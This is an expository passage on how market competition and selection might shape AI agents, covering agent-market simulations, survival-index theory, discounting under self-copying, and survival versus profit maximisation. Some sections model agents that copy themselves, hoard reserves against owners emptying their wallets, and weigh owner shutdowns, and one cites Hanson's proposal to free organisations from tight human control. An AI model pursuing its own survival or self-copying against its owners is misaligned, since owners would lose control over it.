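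The rules of the market had a clearer effect on investment. When agents could see earlier winning prices, they undercut one another, late winning bids fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the budget, and agents trained less. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee made clients better off and usually led to more training. In simulated recessions, agents prompted to think strategically trained in 25.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 8.9 per cent in normal times. This may not show patience, because an agent gives up little income by training when there is hardly any work, and an impatient agent might do the same.

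Work can also become concentrated among a few agents, because one AI agent can do several jobs at once. In runs with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient (0 if all agents have the same amount, close to 1 if one has almost everything) was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. These runs did not use language models, so the results reflect the market's structure rather than any agent's strategy.

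Every agent stays in this labour market until the last round, however badly it does. The simulation leaves out computing costs, so training can reduce an agent's income but can't bankrupt it. Nobody copies the more successful agents.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made agents spend energy to keep running. They ran 24 separate worlds, each with six identical agents, for up to 25 days, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and stopped running at zero. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units.

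In the twelve worlds of the main comparison, the agents used about 3,840 units. They earned 944 of these, a quarter, by solving 62 tasks, and nearly all the rest came from their starting balances. In total, the agents operated for 791 of a possible 1,800 days. The tasks on offer were worth enough to sustain them, at 70 units a day against the roughly 29 that six agents used, but the agents failed to solve most of them.

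Some agents survived longer because others gave them energy. Of 34 gifts to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 brought the recipient up to the amount it needed, so the agents were softening one another's budget constraints much as Andon Labs does for its shop. Zhang and Shang recorded only one transfer in four worlds where energy was displayed but running out had no consequences, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did. The agents still competed for tasks, with 36 promises of access to work. Inequality was higher when the elected leader could hand out the tasks than when the system assigned them at random.

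Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require that agents reproduce and that they differ in ways their offspring inherit. Agents did disappear from these simulations, but none left a copy. All six also began identical, so differences in survival could not reflect inherited differences between them.

*The Energy Society* runs its five agents on different models. In the standard competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days in every run. The two larger ones used more energy than they earned, partly because each token from the largest used 1.5 times as much energy as one from the smallest. They still used more than they earned when every model's tokens used the same amount of energy. Small models would probably have spread if owners had copied the survivors, but the simulation has no copying, and a donation can revive an agent that has run out of energy.

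*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten simulated users chose repeatedly among competing models, favouring those that had answered them correctly. No model was removed. Qwen3, the most accurate, received 58 per cent of questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been present from the start, and 36 per cent if it arrived halfway through. Both markets had the same seven models by then, so a model's share of questions depended on when it arrived as well as on its quality.

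| Study | Do losers disappear? | Do winners leave copies? | Can an agent give up something now for more later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | yes, below a balance of zero | yes, with reworded prompts | no |
| Vallinder and Hughes | yes, the poorer half | yes, newcomers adapt their strategies | yes, through reputation |
| El and Zou | only losing messages | winning messages train the model | no |
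| *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* | no | no | yes, by training |
| Zhang and Shang | yes, at zero energy | no | yes, for example by lending energy |

### Rewards that arrive late

An agent in the arithmetic market can't invest, because each round is independent, the agent has no memory, and its answers don't affect what it can earn in later rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether competition favours patience. To test that, researchers would have to vary how long agents wait for a reward, let them go bankrupt while they wait, and copy the ones that do well. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done all of this.

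The nearest test of delay is a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which children choose between one treat now and two later. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) offered agents 1 point at any time or 2 points if they waited about 20 steps. An agent with a constant discount factor would wait from the start only if that factor was above about 0.966 per step. In 19,200 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 75.9 per cent waited to the end and 12.5 per cent took the single point immediately. The delay was the same throughout, there was no penalty for waiting, and nobody copied the patient agents.

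An agent prompted to play a child had about 66 times the odds of giving in at any step as one prompted to play an adult, and almost every agent waited when its prompt gave no age or appetite. Manakina and colleagues may therefore have measured role-play more than the model's settled preferences. But the distinction hardly matters in a market that copies prompts, because copying an agent's prompt can evidently copy its patience too.

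In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents play a donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99, and most models cooperate more when the factor is higher. The researchers set those factors, so the result shows how patient agents behave, not whether they outlast impatient ones. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) gives each model a simulated lending company with $15 million in cash to run for 132 months. That is long enough for the consequences of early decisions to appear, but the experiment tests models individually, so there is no population for selection to change.

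In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gather energy in a simulated landscape and reproduce. Most reproduced at close to the minimum of 150 units of energy, while a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. These figures don't show which agents' descendants did better. This part of the study used only one small model, because the growing population made the simulation increasingly expensive to run.

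Adding delayed payments to the arithmetic market would be simple. Suppose each agent pays 50 units a round to stay in business. Some prompts lead agents to take quick jobs that bring in 60 every round, and others lead them to take slow jobs that bring in 800 every tenth round. Over ten rounds, slow jobs make a profit of 300 and quick jobs make 100. An agent that takes slow jobs and starts with 1,000 units still has 500 just before its first income arrives. One that starts with 400 goes bankrupt in the ninth round, one round before it would have been paid.

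The copying rule could work against patient agents even if they all started with 1,000. Until the tenth round, an agent on slow jobs loses 50 a round, while an agent on quick jobs makes a profit of 10. If a place became free before then, a rule that copies the most profitable agent so far would copy the one on quick jobs.

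## How much patience competition favours

A rule that copies whichever agent has earned most so far can wipe out agents that wait for larger rewards. Without copying, competition may favour patient agents instead. Economic theory predicts that if traders earn, save and spend their own money for long enough, the most patient will end up with most of the wealth.

### Why patient savers end up with the wealth

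The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1928. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) analysed it for households that have different discount factors and cannot borrow. Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.96 a year and another has 0.95. To the first, £1 next year is worth 96p today, so it saves more whenever its savings earn over 4.2 per cent a year (1/0.96 − 1). The second saves more only when its savings earn over 5.3 per cent.

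If the interest rate is 5 per cent, the household with a discount factor of 0.96 adds to its savings every year, while the household with a discount factor of 0.95 draws its savings down. As the more patient household saves, businesses run out of projects that can pay 5 per cent, and the interest rate falls until it reaches 4.2 per cent, where that household keeps its savings level. At that rate the less patient household keeps withdrawing money until it has none left. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages, although economists later found versions of this economy that never settle into such a state.

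### The survival index

Becker's impatient households always keep their wages, because nobody will lend them money against future pay. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) drops that borrowing limit. Its main results assume complete markets, where traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome that pays only if that outcome happens. Traders can therefore borrow against their future income and bet on anything they disagree about. Whether a trader survives then depends only on its discount factor and beliefs, not on its attitude to risk. A trader that fails to survive still receives an income for ever, but it has promised nearly all of it to others, so its consumption shrinks towards zero. An AI agent in that position could work indefinitely and keep almost none of its earnings.

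Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) contains a version simple enough to work through. Each trader has logarithmic utility, so a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to it whether it is rich or poor. Such a trader spends a fraction 1 − δ of its wealth each period, where δ is its discount factor, and invests the rest. One of two things then happens, A or B. A trader that gives A a probability of π puts a fraction π of its investment into claims that pay £1 after A, and the rest into claims that pay £1 after B. If a claim on A costs q, then after A

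new wealth = old wealth × δ × π / q

After B, 1 − π replaces π, and the price of a claim on B replaces q. All traders pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare two traders' wealth. After A, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's changes by a factor of δ₁π₁ / δ₂π₂, and after B by a factor of δ₁(1 − π₁) / δ₂(1 − π₂).

Over many periods these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If the true probability of A is p, then A happens in about a fraction p of all periods. The logarithm of relative wealth therefore changes by s₁ − s₂ per period on average, where

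s = log δ − D

D = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

The number s is the trader's survival index. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero if π equals p and rises as the beliefs get worse. A trader vanishes if anyone else in the market has a higher index.

If two traders have the same beliefs and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the less patient trader's consumption shrinks by about 1 per cent a year relative to the other's. The ratio halves in about 66 years and falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 220.

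Mistaken beliefs can cancel this advantage. Suppose the traders bet once a year on an event whose true chance is 50 per cent.

| Discount factor | Believed chance | log δ | D | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50% | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| 0.96 | 57.2% | −0.0408 | 0.0105 | −0.0513 |
| 0.96 | 60% | −0.0408 | 0.0204 | −0.0612 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

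A trader with a discount factor of 0.96 who puts the chance at about 57 per cent does no better than a well-informed trader with a factor of 0.95, and one who puts it at 60 per cent loses to that well-informed trader. But the trader in the last row, with a factor of 0.99, is patient enough to beat everyone else in the table, including those who know the true odds. *The Market Organism* shows that prices in such a market average the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so once the 0.99 trader owns nearly everything, the market will keep pricing the event as if it had a 60 per cent chance. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) describes this as a problem with standard evolutionary models, which favour patience so strongly that patient agents beat even smart ones.

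Accuracy matters more when traders bet more often. If they kept the same yearly discount factors but bet every week, the more patient trader would lose its advantage of 0.96 over 0.95 by believing that a 50 per cent chance was 51 per cent, because the error would affect 52 bets a year. An AI agent that trades all day would probably gain more from slightly better forecasts than from slightly more patience.

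### Where the prediction breaks down

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists three situations in which markets may fail to favour correct beliefs: incomplete markets, consumption that grows too quickly, and a correlation between discount factors and beliefs. The 0.99 trader is an example of the third. That market still favours patience, but a mistaken belief spreads with it, much as accuracy fell in the arithmetic market when selection favoured short answers.

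Markets are incomplete if traders cannot insure against everything that might happen to them. Suppose two equally patient agents have no way to insure against a bad month, and one of them overestimates how often bad months occur. That agent will tend to save more as a precaution, and may end up richer than the one that estimates the odds correctly.

Growth matters because it makes saving less attractive. In a growing economy, a trader who saves is giving up money now for the benefit of a richer future self. Ignoring uncertainty, a trader will keep up with the economy only if its savings earn at least

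−log δ + γg

where g is the economy's growth rate and γ measures how strongly the trader dislikes having much more to spend in some years than in others. The trader with the lowest required return ends up with the wealth. At 2 per cent growth, a trader with a discount factor of 0.96 and a γ of 2 needs 8.1 per cent. One with a discount factor of 0.95 and a γ of 1 needs only 7.1 per cent, so the less patient trader wins. If a market for AI services grew by 20 per cent a year, γ would matter ten times as much.

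In *Survival in Speculative Markets*, Dindo (2019) separates how much a trader saves from what it bets on. The saving choice matters through an "effective" discount factor, which reflects how much wealth the trader actually carries forward. A trader may save more because it is patient or because it thinks it has found bargains that others missed. The saving helps the trader either way, even if the bargains are imaginary. In some of Dindo's examples, a trader with correct beliefs vanishes even though all traders have the same preferences.

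The theory may also need a limit on traders' caution. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that better forecasters win if either the economy's total resources or the traders' relative risk aversion has an upper limit, and that this result can't be extended much further. If traders grow more and more cautious as they get richer, even a large disagreement may move very little money between them.

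Even where the prediction holds, it may take a very long time to come true. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) calibrated a model in which traders differed only in their beliefs, and found that selection against the mistaken ones was "excessively slow". Slight differences in preferences could also let a trader with badly mistaken beliefs take over the market. However, a period in the theory can be shorter than a year. If two AI agents had discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 per week, the less patient one's relative consumption would halve in 66 weeks. It is unknown whether trading agents differ that much.

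### Whose patience the market rewards

In all these models, the trader that decides how much to save also owns the savings, which is true of few AI systems. Suppose two trading agents each manage £10,000 and earn 10 per cent a year. One has instructions to prefer larger gains later, but its owner withdraws the profit every December. The other has no such instructions, and its owner leaves all the money in. After ten years the first agent still manages £10,000 and the second manages about £25,900. The second agent manages more because its owner was more patient, and the agents' own discount factors played no part.

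A patient owner can instruct her agent to be patient too. Someone saving for 2050, for example, has a reason to tell her agent to accept projects that pay nothing for five years. But a patient owner can also run an agent that only does quick jobs, as Meta does with Muse. So even if patient investors came to own most of the world's wealth, many of their agents might still do only quick jobs.

An agent that keeps its surplus and decides how to use it is much more like the trader in the theory. An Automaton is meant to work this way, but it can do so only once it has a surplus. The OpenLife agents received an allowance, so saving did not increase their income. For now, the theory applies much more to the owners of AI systems than to the systems themselves.

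### The discount rate that copying favours

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, insist that their work is economics rather than biology. Their traders live forever, and wealth moves between them without inheritance. An agent that pays for copies of itself has to decide when to make them, a choice these traders don't face.

*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) explains that in a growing population, a later birth raises a gene's share by less than an earlier one, because the population is larger by then. The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and their number doubles every four months. One more copy today adds 0.1 per cent to the population. A year from now there will be 8,000 agents, so an agent that waits until then to copy itself must make eight copies to add the same percentage.

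It must also still be running. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that when each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, evolution favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate:

discount rate = log φ − log S

Here φ is the factor by which the population grows each period, after deaths, and S is an individual's chance of surviving the period. The table gives the number of copies a year from now that would match one copy today, with and without a 5 per cent monthly chance that an agent's owner shuts it down.

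| Population doubles every | No shutdowns | 5% monthly chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| year | 2 | 3.7 |
| 4 months | 8 | 15 |
| month | 4,096 | about 7,600 |

Copying therefore favours a particular amount of patience, which depends on the population. If numbers double every four months and nobody shuts agents down, one copy today becomes eight in a year. An agent then ends up with fewer copies than it could have had if it gives up one today for three in a year, or if it takes one today instead of twenty in a year.

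The same formula implies that the favoured discount rate would not change if shutdowns became more common for every agent, because population growth would fall by exactly as much as the death rate rose. A higher risk that affected only one kind of agent would still make waiting less worthwhile for that kind.

This is consistent with Becker's result that the most patient household always wins, because Becker's households choose between saving money and spending it, while the copying agents choose between two ways of investing it. Even the most patient household will turn down a project that pays 2 per cent if it can earn 4.2 per cent elsewhere. For an agent that copies itself, the population's growth rate is the return that other investments have to beat. Competition favours agents that spend as little as possible on anything except growth, and that accept a delay only if it yields more than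 growing now. In a fast-growing population, such an agent would reject an investment that tripled its money in a year, so it could look very impatient.

### Growth, kinship and shared disasters

If a population stops growing, one of the two reasons for discounting disappears. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models people who multiply until their environment can support no more. Selection favours those who act as if they gave equal weight to every generation's welfare per head. Population growth can still produce a discount rate, because a sack of grain does less for each person when there are twice as many people to feed. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. People in rich Western countries save much less than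 this theory predicts.

Rogers also accounts for kinship. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent should give up one unit of its own welfare only if a child gains at least two a generation later. This implies a discount rate of log 2 per generation, which Rogers puts at about 2 per cent a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection: comment*, accept the basic insight but show that the 2 per cent figure does not follow. The halving would not apply to exact copies of an AI agent, because a copy inherits all of its parent's instructions. Hanson (1997), in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, considers the opposite extreme, an idea with only a 10 per cent chance of being present in a future host, and concludes that it should be even more impatient than a gene.

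None of these theories fits the data well on its own. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that people discount the future by as much as 12 to 20 per cent a year. Among hunter-gatherers, yearly death rates run from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty, and over two million years the human population hardly grew on average, so growth plus mortality comes to a few per cent a year at most, well below those estimates.

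Shared disasters may explain part of the gap. Suppose a population of agents doubles every four months for two years, which multiplies it by 64. Then a crash removes 63 out of every 64 agents and the cycle starts again. Selection still favours steep discounting, even though average growth over the whole cycle is zero, because the crash hits early and late copiers equally hard and leaves their shares of the population unchanged. An agent that waits a year still needs eight copies for each one it gave up. If human history also alternated between long periods of growth and sudden collapses, evolution could have made people far more impatient than the long-run average growth rate suggests.

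### Hanson's case for long views

The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition will eventually favour the far-sighted. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that genes, organisms and cultures have always competed to control the future, yet nearly all their behaviour is short-term. He argues that this is because planning far ahead is very difficult. Predators plan within a single chase, farmers learned to store grain for a year, and modern organisations can manage modest plans for a few years. He notes that even machine-learning systems selected for how a game ends mostly win by reacting to their immediate situation.

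Hanson expects that if competition goes on long enough, some organisations or cultures will come to care about the distant future, plan for it well, and gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest. Any firm, city or religion that learns to plan further ahead will benefit, so no global agreement is necessary. He calls the day when such planners take over "Long View Day" and thinks it would be very good, since most of today's institutions neglect the future.

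Hanson's main evidence for that neglect, in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, is that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth. If investments earn 5 per cent a year and the economy grows by 3 per cent, a family, church or company that reinvests everything will multiply its share of the economy by about 47 in 200 years. Hanson asks why so few try this if anyone with a long view can gain influence over the future so easily. Under Hansson and Stuart's theory, the gap also suggests that people save less than selection favours, since saving that much would push the return on investment down to the growth rate.

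Hanson offers three possible answers. Genes may still control how far ahead cultures look, people may be too bad at long-term planning to be trusted with the money, or cultures may not have learned yet to plan for the long term. He favours the last. He also points out that careers encourage bad long-term plans, because a failed five-year plan can ruin its author, but planners will have retired before anyone finds out that a fifty-year plan has failed.

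One remedy Hanson considers is to free some organisations from tight human control, let them reinvest everything they own, and select those that grow best. The survival index would apply to an AI system under nearly the same conditions. Hanson admits he is uneasy about powerful entities whose preferences differ from people's, but he worries that everyone may otherwise continue to neglect the future.

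High returns are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Wars, thefts, taxes and bad managers destroy many fortunes over 200 years, and the average return on surviving investments leaves those losses out. If an investor in the example had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. On average, its share of the economy would shrink slightly over that time, despite the extra return.

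A reader of the same post objects that ageing explains most discounting, because few people want to save money for when they are too old to enjoy it. This may well be true of people, but organisations and software need not age in that way, so the objection helps Hanson's case about them.

Competition may also weaken before far-sighted competitors win. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that anyone with plans for the distant future has to take rivals very seriously, since a firm with slightly higher costs can easily survive another year but probably not several decades. One reader replies that states which would once have lost their territory to stronger neighbours now survive because the great powers discourage conquest. A soft budget constraint similarly keeps a loss-making AI product in the market. If such protection lasts for generations, small advantages in patience may never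 have time to add up.

Hanson's argument also combines patience with an objective about the distant future, and competition need not favour both. Suppose two agents start in 2026 with equal sums of money and earn the same return. The first aims only to reinvest whatever it earns. The second wants a certain forest to be standing in 2100 and spends 1 per cent of its wealth on it each year. By 2100 the second agent will have a little under half as much money as the first. It could keep up by saving everything until 2099, and until then the two agents' accounts would look the same. But it would fall behind the first agent when it bought the forest.

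## Why the most profitable system may not be the one that survives

If two agents earn the same steady return, the one that saves more always ends up richer, but few businesses earn a steady return. An agent that makes $10 a day on average may make $60 on Monday and lose $50 on Tuesday, and a long enough run of bad days will empty its account. When income fluctuates, the policy that earns the most for an agent's owner may differ from the one that keeps the agent running.

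Dutta and Radner built a model of this conflict to test Alchian and Friedman's argument that competition leaves profit-maximisers in the market. A firm starts with some capital, has earnings that vary at random around an average, and fails when its capital reaches zero. Its manager decides when to pay investors and may also choose how risky the firm's work is. They define profit as expected discounted payments to investors rather than as earnings, because a firm that maximised its earnings would never pay investors. Each payment would bring failure closer without adding to earnings.

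### Why the profit-maximiser fails

Money in a firm's account helps it survive losses, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Past some point, another dollar in reserve adds less than a dollar to what the owner can expect to be paid, so the owner would rather have it now. The most profitable policy is therefore to pay out nothing while the balance is below a certain level, and to pay out everything above that level as soon as it comes in. This assumes that returns fall as the firm's capital grows. Otherwise, maximum profit in the model would be either zero or infinite.

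A firm with this policy can never build up more than a fixed reserve. Each time its balance reaches that level, there is some chance that losses will empty the account before the balance returns to it. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each time, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 such cycles and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Given unlimited time, the firm is certain to fail, however much capital it started with.

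A firm that pays out less than it earns may last for ever. If it pays a steady amount below its mean earnings, then

probability of ruin = exp(−2 × (mean earnings − payout) × balance / variance)

Suppose an agent earns $10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $40 (a variance of 1,600), and has $500 in its account.

| Daily payout | Probability that the agent ever runs out of money |
|---|---|
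| $0 | 0.2% |
| $3 | 1.3% |
| $6 | 8% |
| $9 | 54% |
| $10 | 100% |

An agent that pays out $6 a day adds $4 a day to its balance on average, so if it survives the early months, it will probably never fail. Starting with $1,000 instead of $500 reduces its risk of ruin from 8 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

But its owner could make more money. If she discounts the future by 1 per cent a day, $6 a day for as long as the agent lasts is worth about $580 to her. According to the formula in Dutta and Radner's proof, her best policy is to take out $128 immediately, leave $372 as a reserve, and withdraw anything above that from then on. This is worth about $1,128, nearly twice as much, although the agent will last only about two years on average.

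The size of the reserve depends on how patient the owner is.

| Owner's discount rate | Most profitable reserve | Average life from a full reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a day | $262 | 6 months |
| 1% a day | $372 | 2.2 years |
| 0.1% a day | $763 | 300 years |

An agent's eventual failure can therefore be certain but too remote to matter. An owner who discounts by 0.1 per cent a day values a dollar next year at about 69 cents, which is fairly impatient, yet her agent would last for centuries if nothing else changed. Larger swings in income make failure come sooner. If the standard deviation of income were $120 instead of $40, she would keep a reserve of about $3,500, but her agent would last only about 24 years. Among profit-maximisers, those with patient owners and steady income survive much longer than the rest.

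*Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (Radner, 1996) describes an exception in which even a profit-maximising firm may survive for ever. This can happen if there is a limit on how fast the owner can withdraw money and the firm earns more than that limit on average. For example, software that capped withdrawals from the agent's wallet at $6 a day would let the balance grow well past the level the owner would choose.

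The agent's choice of risk also depends on how much it has in reserve. Suppose it can choose between its usual jobs and safer ones that bring in $8 a day with a standard deviation of $20. When its reserve is nearly empty, a profit-maximising agent chooses the work with the highest ratio of mean income to variance, which here is the safer jobs. An agent that cared only about survival would make the same choice. When the reserve is full, the profit-maximising agent chooses the work with the highest mean income, however risky. Someone who watched it only when its reserve was nearly empty might therefore conclude that it had a strong wish to survive.

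Some people seem to value a business's survival for its own sake. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) let people withdraw earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. They moved towards the most profitable policy when it also made survival likely, but persistently kept too much cash in reserve when profit and survival were sharply at odds. Ordinary caution about risk can't explain this, because Oprea shows in a supplement that hoarding made their earnings more variable. People who write spending rules for agents may build in the same tendency, so agents could have large reserves before any selection takes place.

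### Who remains after a long time

Dutta and Radner find that investors often have no reason to refuse to fund someone who puts survival ahead of profit. Suppose the best agent business could return $1.50 in present value for each dollar invested, while investors can get $1.20 elsewhere. Its founder can pay them $1.20 and use the other 30 cents to build up a reserve, leaving them no worse off than if they had invested elsewhere.

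This slack exists if firms differ so much in productivity that only a negligible share can earn the highest return, or if starting a firm involves no sunk costs (money that can't be recovered). If neither condition holds, there may be enough firms capable of the highest return to absorb all the available money. Every firm that gets funding must then maximise profit, and will eventually fail.

Firms that put survival first accumulate where there is slack. Suppose 100 agents start up every month. Ninety-five maximise profit and last 26 months on average. The other five are cautious, and four of them never fail. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 2,470, while the number of permanent survivors grows by 48 a year. The survivors take about 51 years to catch up, and about 500 years to outnumber the profit-maximisers by ten to one. Dutta and Radner prove that almost all surviving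 firms will eventually be ones that did not maximise profit, but a market for AI agents could change completely long before that happened.

Copying could also weaken the result. Dutta and Radner say that where there are sunk costs, the traditional argument holds if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since investors would then fund only profit-maximising copies. Even a short delay in copying restores their own conclusion. AI agents are closer to this exception than most businesses because their prompts and weights are easy to copy, although their customers, reputation and access to chips are not.

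Which kind of firm wins also depends on whether we count firms or money. *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) compares firms that maximise expected profit with firms that maximise their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The firms meet at random and differ only in their objectives. In the long run, those that put survival first always make up more than half of the population, but the profit-maximisers hold at least half of the wealth and may hold nearly all of it.

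### Stakes that are too large

The agent with $500 earns about the same amount whatever its balance. In other businesses, earnings grow with the money invested. An agent that buys goods to resell, for example, can spend a tenth of its money on the next batch or all of it. Suppose each batch is equally likely to gain 60 per cent or lose 50 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent, so an agent that wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything each time.

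On a typical path, this agent loses nearly all its money. One gain and one loss together multiply its balance by 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, so its wealth shrinks by about 11 per cent a round. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 rounds.

| Share staked each round | Average balance | Balance after 50 gains and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | $229 | $151 |
| One third | $522 | $100 |
| One half | $1,181 | $28 |
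| Everything | $13,150 | less than one cent |

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a stake of a fraction f, this means maximising the average logarithm of the growth factor:

½ log(1 + 0.6f) + ½ log(1 − 0.5f)

On a typical path, wealth grows fastest at f = 1/6, by about 0.4 per cent a round. An agent that stakes more than a third can expect its wealth to shrink.

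The high averages in the table come from a few very lucky agents. An agent that stakes everything needs at least 60 gains in 100 rounds to finish ahead, and only about 3 per cent manage it. But the richest of a thousand such agents would probably finish with far more money than any of a thousand careful ones, so a rule that copied the richest agent at that point would spread the strategy of staking everything.

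In a real market, the odds depend on prices, and so on what everyone else does. Blume and Easley explain in their survey of market selection that markets still favour the rules that make a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. A perfectly rational trader can lose out to one whose rule makes no sense as a way of pursuing any goal. The survival index can leave out attitudes to risk because its traders are fully insured, but an agent with $500 and no insurance has to consider how much it stakes.

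### Outlasting a rival by harming it

A firm may also survive by giving up profit to hurt its competitors. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that this can work if the firm has market power, meaning that its own decisions can affect prices. Such a "spiteful" firm lowers its own chance of survival but lowers its rivals' chances more.

For example, suppose two companies are the only sellers of an AI service. The price of a job is $100 minus $1 for every job the two companies do in total that day. Each job costs the company $10 to do, and each company also has fixed costs of $550 a day.

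| Jobs a day (first company, second company) | Price | First company's daily result | Second company's daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | $40 | +$350 | +$350 |
| 45, 30 | $25 | +$125 | −$100 |
| 45, 22 | $33 | +$485 | −$44 |

At 30 jobs each, neither company can make more money by changing only its own output. If the first company then expands to 45 jobs, its profit falls by $225 a day, while the second's falls by $450, which puts it at a loss. Even if the second makes its best response and cuts back to 22 jobs, it still loses $44 a day. Unless someone covers its losses, it will eventually close.

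One seller among a thousand could not do this, because its extra jobs would hardly change the price and it would mostly hurt itself. Spite is therefore a more plausible way to survive for the few companies that train leading models than for one small agent that matches invoices. Spite also doesn't require a plan. A company might expand because it expects to recover the lost profit later, or because its managers habitually chase market share, and the second company would close in either case.

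### A better case for profit-maximisers

Profit-maximisers do better in a market without bad luck. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that cannot borrow and must buy their inputs with retained earnings. Each firm has one owner, who decides how much of its revenue to spend on herself and how much to reinvest. If two owners have the same discount factor and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's capital shrinks towards zero. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, only profit-maximisers survive.

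This is compatible with Dutta and Radner's result because "profit-maximising" means different things in the two models. Blume and Easley's firm gets as much revenue as it can from the money it has. Dutta and Radner's firm also decides when to pay money out, and it fails because it pays out too much to survive every run of losses.

An owner's patience can make up for a less efficient firm. In Blume and Easley's numerical examples, an owner reinvests a share of revenue equal to her discount factor. If a firm gets back $1.10 for every dollar it spends and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90, its capital shrinks by 1 per cent a period. A firm that gets back only $1.06, but whose more patient owner has a discount factor of 0.95, grows by 0.7 per cent a period and will eventually replace the first.

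Efficient firms can disappear even when all owners are equally patient. Blume and Easley simulate an economy with two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, as a software company might want both code and tests. If firms that mostly write code expand after a good year, they produce too much code, its price collapses and they lose money. Firms that mostly write tests then expand too far as well. If people are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings never die down.

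In some of these simulations, the two most efficient firms vanish and two less efficient ones take over the market. The survivors produce a more even mix of the two goods, so price swings probably hurt them less, much as a smaller stake protects the reselling agent. In a related case, a newcomer with better technology starts with a third of all the capital and still loses it. A better AI agent could fail the same way if it specialised too narrowly.

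Capital markets don't necessarily correct this. Once investors can put money into any firm, selection acts on the investors, and unprofitable firms survive as long as the people who believe in them have money. In one example, an investor keeps putting an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. His rival expects the prices that would hold if everybody were rational, so he misjudges the actual prices. The rival takes over the market only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of the wealth.

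Blume and Easley leave chance out of these models, but they conjecture, without proof, that under uncertainty selection would favour firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue. This would extend the Kelly criterion to firms.

### What survival rewards in an agent

An agent that has to survive on its own money benefits from keeping a reserve and being cautious about risk. Neither requires an objective about the distant future. An agent might have an instruction to keep 60 days of costs in its account and never stake more than a sixth of its balance, and it could follow both rules without representing anything beyond its current task.

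Reserves help only if the owners leave them in place. Dutta and Radner point out that shareholders could take over a firm whose manager hoards too much money, although takeovers are expensive enough to protect many managers. An AI agent has much less protection if its owner has the password to its wallet and can easily empty it.

Running out of money may hardly matter to an agent whose owner can refill its account. For the owner who discounts by 1 per cent a day, an agent with a full reserve of $372 is worth $1,000. If the account runs dry, refilling it gains her $628, less any fees and trouble. Dutta and Radner also consider this case. If refinancing is cheap, a profit-maximising firm can fail repeatedly and still stay in business. If it becomes more expensive each time, the owner will eventually give up.

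But once the owner covers every loss, the agent can continue only as long as her money lasts, so the ruin formula applies to her balance. She may even prefer agents that would soon go bankrupt on their own. Suppose she runs 1,000 agents that resell goods. Each stakes all its money every round, and she then divides the total equally among them. If their results are independent, the good and bad ones mostly average out, and her wealth grows by almost 5 per cent a round. If each agent staked only a sixth of its money, her wealth would grow by less than 1 per cent a round.

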